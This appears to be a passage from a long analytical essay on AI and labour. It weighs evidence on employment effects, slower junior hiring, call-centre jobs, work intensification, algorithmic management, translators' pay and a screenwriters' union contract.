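The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has produced the most quoted evidence that AI has had little effect on employment so far. It tracks the mix of occupations because large-scale automation by AI would leave fewer people in the jobs at greatest risk, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains. The lab's first report, covering 33 months after ChatGPT's release, found that the mix was broadly stable. The latest update, on 14 October 2026, still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

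This seriously weakens the claim that mass replacement has already begun. But the method doesn't measure changes within an occupation. If a company stops hiring junior programmers and hires the same number of senior ones instead, the mix of occupations stays the same.

Losses among young people also hardly register in a national total. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of employees, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even if AI caused the whole difference of 21 points in their employment growth, total employment would be lower by less than

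10% × 57% × 21% ≈ 1.2%

Employment across the sample grew by about 6% over the same period, so it would have been easy to miss.

Many young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI find other work. The 11% fall in exposed jobs would have cut total employment in this age group by about six percentage points, but growth in other jobs offset most of that, and total employment fell only 1.9%. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a warehouse is counted as employed in these figures.

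This may explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They expected an effect to be most likely to appear that summer, since AI use at work had become widespread and graduates were looking for their first jobs. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. Evidence of weaker junior hiring in exposed jobs therefore does not yet show a general rise in graduate unemployment.

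### Slower hiring without layoffs

Unemployment can rise even if firms do not dismiss anyone extra. If a share *s* of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and become unemployed, and a share *f* of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s ÷ (s + f)

With *s* at 1.5% and *f* at 30%, unemployment is 4.8%. If employers hire more slowly and *f* falls to 25%, unemployment rises to 5.7%, even though the risk of losing a job hasn't changed.

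*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, especially among the young. It has risen because people are taking longer to find work, not because more of them are losing it. An earlier study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) had found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations. Kaymak's data are more recent, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on one survey. In late November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that AI may also be slowing hiring in the wider economy.

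As with Procter & Gamble's plan, a company can shrink a long way without dismissing anybody. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, estimates that 30% to 45% of staff at American call centres leave each year. If the fictional phone company stopped replacing its 500 support agents and 30% of them left every year, it would reach 100 after

ln(0.2) ÷ ln(0.7) ≈ 4.5 years

At 45%, it would take about 2.7 years. The company would have eliminated 400 jobs without giving notice or paying severance, and Challenger's count would not include them.

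### Call centres

If AI has reduced employment anywhere, it should have done so first in customer service, because the work is mostly language, companies record it in detail, and many agents already follow scripts.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that employment in the industry worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio, which sells workforce data, has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009. Employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries.

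Yet call centres are still hiring in the Philippines, one of the main countries to which rich countries outsource calls. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites industry association figures showing that contact centres and related office services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million.

Both reports can be true, since world employment can fall while one country gains. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by 106,000, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline. Some of those jobs may have gone to Manila. But moving a job abroad does not reduce the world total, so offshoring alone can't explain Revelio's figure if Revelio counts agents in poorer countries as reliably as those in rich ones.

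Before ChatGPT was released, call-centre employment in middle-income countries rose in step with other office work. Since then it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump is also an unlikely explanation. AI is the obvious explanation, although companies have also been moving customers to apps and web forms that don't use AI.

AI might even be helping the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that "we can trade labor more easily across countries" when language is less of a barrier. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If software helps an agent in Manila serve a customer in Ohio, an American may lose a job because of AI even though a person still does the work, as could happen at Presto's drive-throughs.

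Growth in the Philippines does not prove that AI has displaced nobody there either. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance raised the number of problems that support agents solved per hour by 15%. If every Philippine agent had gained that much, the industry would have needed about

1.68 million × 1.15 ≈ 1.93 million

people to do the same work without AI, or 250,000 more than it employed. Some of the work might not have come to the Philippines at the higher cost, so this is an upper limit on the jobs lost, not an estimate.

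The industry has cut its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million. These targets cover a wider group of about 1.9 million workers. AI may not explain the whole cut, because the old target required growth of 9.6% a year, while the new one requires about 4%, close to what the industry achieved in 2025. Punongbayan thinks the old target was partly too ambitious. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also slow hiring before any of them becomes law.

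The wider growth in office work has done little to help people who leave call centres. Revelio found that only 10.8% of those in middle-income countries who moved to another job went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### What each side has to explain

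Advocates of the replacement view have to explain why the effects are still so small. They can fairly dismiss the Danish result as a study of early chatbots, but not the Yale update or the summer 2026 results for graduates, because by then AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Even if AI caused the entire employment gap among young Americans, and everyone in that gap were unemployed, this would add only about one percentage point to the unemployment rate. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment by 2030 could still come true, but that would require a sharp break from the data so far.

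The losses have appeared roughly where the replacement view predicts, among freelance writers, call-centre agents and young people whose work AI can do outright. Critics are right that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but those who say it replaces nobody need another explanation for each of these declines, and interest rates cannot explain all of them.

The American payroll data are particularly hard to reconcile with labour-process theory. Under the Babbage principle, we would expect employers to keep a few skilled workers and hire lower-paid ones for the remaining work. Instead, employers in occupations exposed to AI have kept their experienced workers and hired fewer beginners, who are usually paid the least. Base pay has not diverged as employment has. A defender of the theory could reply that software is now the cheap labour, but that would concede that software is replacing workers.

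The story critique is more plausible, because firms may have stopped hiring juniors in the expectation that AI would soon do their work, as many executives said in the Harvard survey. Payroll totals would look the same if AI were already doing that work. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to record what happened to individual junior posts after someone left: whether the firm refilled the post, gave its tasks to software that was already working, or left the remaining staff to cover them.

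## What happens to the work that remains

Most people in jobs exposed to AI still have those jobs, and labour-process theory is mainly about them. It predicts that they will do more work in a shift, that their jobs will need less skill and pay less, and that software and managers will take over decisions about the work. *What is AI Doing to Job Quality?*, a chapter on working conditions, argues that companies' use of AI already often intensifies work, increases surveillance and limits autonomy. But these changes do not always happen together, and some workers have gained from AI.

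### Who keeps the time that AI saves

The best-known evidence of intensification comes from a US technology company with about 200 employees. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, described it in "AI Doesn't Reduce Work, It Intensifies It" (Harvard Business Review, February 2026). Ye told Laura Counts in an interview that for eight months she regularly watched people work and attended their meetings. She also interviewed more than 40 employees, asking what they now attempted that they would not have tried before.

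Ye found three kinds of extra work. Employees took on tasks that a colleague used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They worked during what had been breaks, sending the AI a request at lunch, before a meeting or in the evening. They also did several things at once, such as reviewing code while AI agents ran in the background. Often no manager had asked for this. One employee quoted in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

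This resembles Burawoy's machine shop more than Taylor's. People enjoyed the momentum of working with the AI, but some felt stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Burawoy's machinists, though, limited their output to protect their easy quotas. Ye describes no such restraint at the technology company and warns that extra effort can gradually become the expected standard.

Her study is good evidence of how intensification happens but not of how common it is. It covers one company, in an industry where there is always another feature to build, and has no comparison group of similar employees without AI.

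*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports different results from a national survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. For each task, workers estimated how AI had changed the hours it took and how much they now produced, with their earlier output set at 100. Those who had used AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working, although about half of them saved little or no time. The time they saved had almost no relationship to changes in their output (a correlation of 0.008). The share of their time at work spent on breaks or idle rose by 1.3 percentage points.

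Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, but their figures suggest that leisure absorbed less than half of the saving. Suppose someone is at work for 40 hours a week and actively working for 36 of them:

time saved = 3.8% × 36 hours ≈ 82 minutes

extra leisure at work = 1.3% × 40 hours ≈ 31 minutes

The other 51 minutes must have gone on something else, such as shorter days. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that output stayed the same. The correlation would be zero if every user produced 10% more regardless of how much time they saved. Workers' estimates are also unreliable. METR's programmers, for example, wrongly thought AI had sped them up. Random errors in either estimate would hide a real relationship.

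Later work by the same researchers supports the finding. Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output* reports that their June 2026 paper put the saving at 3.9%, or 1.5 hours a week. Asia Business Daily's *52% of Office Workers Say "Hiring Decreased After AI Introduction"* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Korean office workers under a headline saying that workloads had stayed the same or grown. The two surveys can both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because someone who finishes an unchanged workload sooner has more time to rest.

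Whether workers keep the time they save depends largely on who decides how much work there is. Suh and Oh point out that many salaried employees have a fixed amount to produce and can stop when they finish. The American programmers had no such stopping point, and a support agent who finishes early gets the next customer. The Korean workers' leisure may be temporary. Suh and Oh expect that turning saved time into output will require new incentives and redesigned jobs, and labour-process theory predicts that managers will introduce them once they notice the slack.

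### A tool that makes beginners better

The most detailed evidence on skill comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 agents as a large software firm gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could ignore. It raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% for beginners and less skilled agents. The most experienced agents gained very little. The journal version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) puts the average at 15% and reports a small fall in the quality of the best agents' work.

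The assistant learned the best agents' practices from past conversations and passed them on to everyone else. With its help, agents with two months' experience did as well as unaided agents with more than six months'. Gathering workers' knowledge in this way is close to the first step of Taylor's programme, except that nobody had to write the knowledge down as rules.

Beginners seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down, agents who had been using it still solved problems faster than they had before it arrived. If deskilling means that workers know less, this is evidence against it. Agents who used the assistant were also less likely to leave, and customers treated them better.

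The effect on bargaining power may be quite different. Suppose a beginner earns $20 an hour and solves 2 problems in that time, while an expert earns $30 and solves 3. Each costs the company $10 per problem, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other. Now the assistant raises the beginner's output by 34%, to 2.68 problems, and leaves the expert's unchanged. To match the beginner's cost per problem, the expert would have to accept

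$20 × 3 ÷ 2.68 ≈ $22.40

an hour. The expert's premium over a beginner falls from 50% to 12%, although the expert is as good as ever. A threat to resign also loses force when a newcomer can learn the job in a third of the time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that companies might respond by hiring more beginners, deskilling jobs or building systems that replace less skilled workers. Software that can coach a beginner through a task may soon be able to do the task itself. The researchers also note that companies generally do not pay top agents for the conversations that train such tools, which makes those agents unpaid data workers. Their data do not include wages, so they cannot show whether experts' pay fell. In American payroll records, the fall in hiring is among beginners, which suggests that companies have not generally replaced experts with assisted beginners.

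AI does not always teach the people who use it. *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of unions, cites an Anthropic study in which programmers who used AI worked no faster and showed 17% less mastery of the skill. The results may differ because the support agents still had to deal with the customer after reading a suggestion, whereas a programmer can often accept an answer without working out why it is right.

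### When software takes the easy part

A telemarketing experiment had nearly the opposite result for weaker workers. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), from Temple University's Translational Research Center, summarises the study. Nan Jia, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned 3,144 prospective credit-card customers either to teams in which people did everything or to teams in which a chatbot made the first approach and passed on only the customers who showed interest. The 40 sales agents came from the top and bottom of the skill range.

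Agents working with the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many questions that lay outside its training, and sold nearly twice as many cards. Most of the benefit went to the stronger agents. In Luo, Jia and colleagues' *From Mundane to Creative*, the stronger agents describe feeling elated, and the weaker ones nervous and demoralised. Agents had previously spent much of the day on people who hung up, which was tedious but easy. Once the chatbot handled those calls, almost everyone the agents spoke to was a serious customer, who asked harder questions.

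The support assistant helped with every conversation, while the telemarketing chatbot removed the simple ones. Weaker workers gained in the first call centre and struggled in the second mainly because the companies had divided the work differently. The telemarketing result is hard to reconcile with a general theory of deskilling, because the remaining job required more skill. It fits much better with the prediction that work intensifies.

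Occupational data also show a mixed pattern. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) uses the O\*NET database to track the abilities, skills and knowledge that jobs required from 2011 to 2025. Greater exposure to AI was associated with higher requirements for some of these capabilities, which does not fit Braverman's account, but also with a narrowing of the range that jobs required, which does.

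A narrower job can pay well while the speciality is scarce, but it leaves the worker with less to fall back on if AI becomes able to do that work. Most of the period studied came before ChatGPT, however, and official descriptions may miss what people do daily. At the company Ye studied, jobs became broader. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, similarly report that in some workplaces AI lets less experienced people do tasks once reserved for specialists.

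### Surveillance and the wage premium

Sangwoo Lee's study of European workplaces separates the AI tools that workers use from algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or assesses their work. According to the University of Warwick's *How the interaction of AI and algorithmic management shapes job quality outcomes*, people who used AI under little algorithmic control earned a premium of 21 percentage points relative to their country's median pay, and kept their autonomy. Those who used AI almost as much but under intensive surveillance earned half that premium. If median pay is €3,000 a month, the first group would earn about €3,630 and the second about €3,315.

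Lee argues that the pay gap arises because surveillance lets employers keep more of what AI adds. This is plausible, because an employer who can see how long a task takes can raise the target when AI speeds it up. But employers may also choose to monitor jobs that would have paid less anyway, so surveillance may not explain the whole gap.

The worst-off group in Lee's study faced intensive algorithmic management without using AI tools. They had much less autonomy and more intense work, and earned no premium. Uber drivers are in a similar position. Oxford research cited by the TUC found that after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in Britain in 2023, drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, while Uber's share of fares rose from roughly 25% to 29%. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that digital monitoring and algorithmic management are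 spreading well beyond platforms like Uber.

But autonomy did not protect people from pressure. The AI users with the most freedom had the worst working hours of any group, because others expected fast results from them. An employer may not need to watch people who already push themselves. Friedman's "responsible autonomy" and Ye's account of the American company both describe this combination of freedom and pressure well.

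The customer-support assistant is evidence against the stronger claim that employers will choose tools that workers must obey, because the software firm chose one that its agents could overrule. Agents, including those who were sceptical at first, followed more of its suggestions over time, but that could be because the suggestions were useful.

### Translators: from writing to correcting

Machine translation has changed translators' work. In post-editing, software translates a text and a person corrects the result. In a late-2025 survey of members of Quebec's professional association, more respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating to post-editing (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026, *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*).

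Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, asked 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland what they charged. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. A translator who used to earn €250 a day from 2,500 words must now correct

€250 ÷ €0.06 ≈ 4,170 words

to earn the same, or 67% more. Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports the same change in subtitling, where many agencies now send freelancers a machine translation to correct, expect them to work much faster and have cut their rates accordingly.

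Paying by the word also makes the translator bear the cost of bad software, because a poor machine draft takes longer to correct and the agency pays no more for it. With an hourly rate, the client pays for the extra time. Swiss freelancers mostly charged their direct clients by the hour for post-editing, at an average of 94 francs, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising translations. Even in Belgium, the few agencies that paid by the hour gave about €33 for post-editing and €35 for translation, though these averages come from only seven and five translators.

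The pricing method may therefore matter more than the change in the task. But the Swiss translators were also more experienced and did more of their post-editing for direct clients, which may be why they could insist on hourly rates. In Switzerland, 60% of translators were satisfied with their income, compared with 38% in Belgium.

Post-editing doesn't obviously take less skill than translating, since someone who cannot read the original will not notice when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. Agencies often send the corrections to the same freelancers and pay them less, rather than giving the work to lower-paid people as they would under the Babbage principle. Machine translation has weakened translators' bargaining position, because the agency now has a usable draft before it hires anyone.

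The British *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) found that translators who did more post-editing reported less control over their work and felt their pay was less fair. Post-editing may have reduced their control, but some of them may have accepted it because they already had little choice of work.

It is hard to know how many translators have lost their jobs, because official statistics often combine them with interpreters and count freelancers poorly. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American localities where Google Translate use had grown at different rates. They estimated that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023. That figure represents jobs that were never created rather than dismissals, and most of the period studied came before ChatGPT.

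More translators may leave the profession, and fewer may replace them. In Quebec, 29% of those who answered were thinking of leaving because of AI, while 53% were not. Of the 48 who could supervise students, nearly half had become less willing or unwilling to do so. In a European industry survey quoted by Girletti and Lefer, the share of new freelancers who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% in 2024 to 41% in 2025.

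Some survey results are less gloomy. Girletti and Lefer also cite a 2024 survey in which about 70% of respondents said their rates had held steady or risen. Although many Belgian translators were unhappy with their income, 64% were satisfied with their work overall.

### What a union contract can change

Freelance translators have little collective power over rates. Girletti and Lefer note that in some cases the law discourages their associations even from collecting and publishing what members charge. Hollywood screenwriters do similar work with words but have a union that can strike, and in 2023 they stopped work for nearly five months, partly over AI. The resulting agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the studios took effect on 25 September 2023 and ran until 1 May 2026. On AI, it set these terms:

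- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from generative AI.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, though a writer may use it with the studio's consent.
- If a studio asks a writer to work from an unpublished AI draft, that draft cannot reduce the writer's pay or credit.

The last term protects screenwriters from the kind of pay cut the Belgian translators took. An agency in Belgium pays 40% less because a machine produced the first version, but a studio must pay the screenwriter as if there were no machine draft. However, the agreement doesn't require studios to buy a minimum number of scripts, so it protects the price of the work better than the number of writers.

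Few contracts go as far. The nurses' contract at Montefiore, for instance, guarantees the union only a meeting. The TUC wants the British government to extend legal bargaining rights to cover new technology. Its approach has some wider support. Social Europe's *Digitalisation and job quality* (2024) finds that digital technology has better effects on work where institutions protect workers, and Noble's comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg suggests the same.

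### Which predictions hold

Labour-process theory does better on effort and pay than on skill.

| Prediction | Where the evidence supports it | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| People do more in the same time | Technology staff with no natural limit on their work; telemarketers whose easy calls have gone | Korean employees who took some of the saved time as leisure |
| Jobs need less skill | Some support work, where beginners now need less experience | Telemarketing, where the remaining calls are harder |
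| Pay falls | Post-editing for agencies at a price per word | European AI users, who earn a premium even under surveillance |
| Workers lose control | Workers under algorithmic management who have no AI tools of their own | Support agents who can ignore the assistant |

The theory's main mistake is expecting these changes to depend on one another. Translators can lose income without their work becoming simpler, and programmers can work harder without a manager telling them to. An employer can pay less for a skill it still needs if software has made workers with that skill easier to replace.

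The 100 agents left at the fictional phone company would probably work harder, because the software has taken the simple calls and another customer is always waiting. Their pay could rise or fall. If the difficult calls need years of experience, the agents are in a good position to ask for higher pay. If the company trains an assistant on their best answers, a beginner may soon be able to handle many of the same calls, so the agents would do better to negotiate before that happens.
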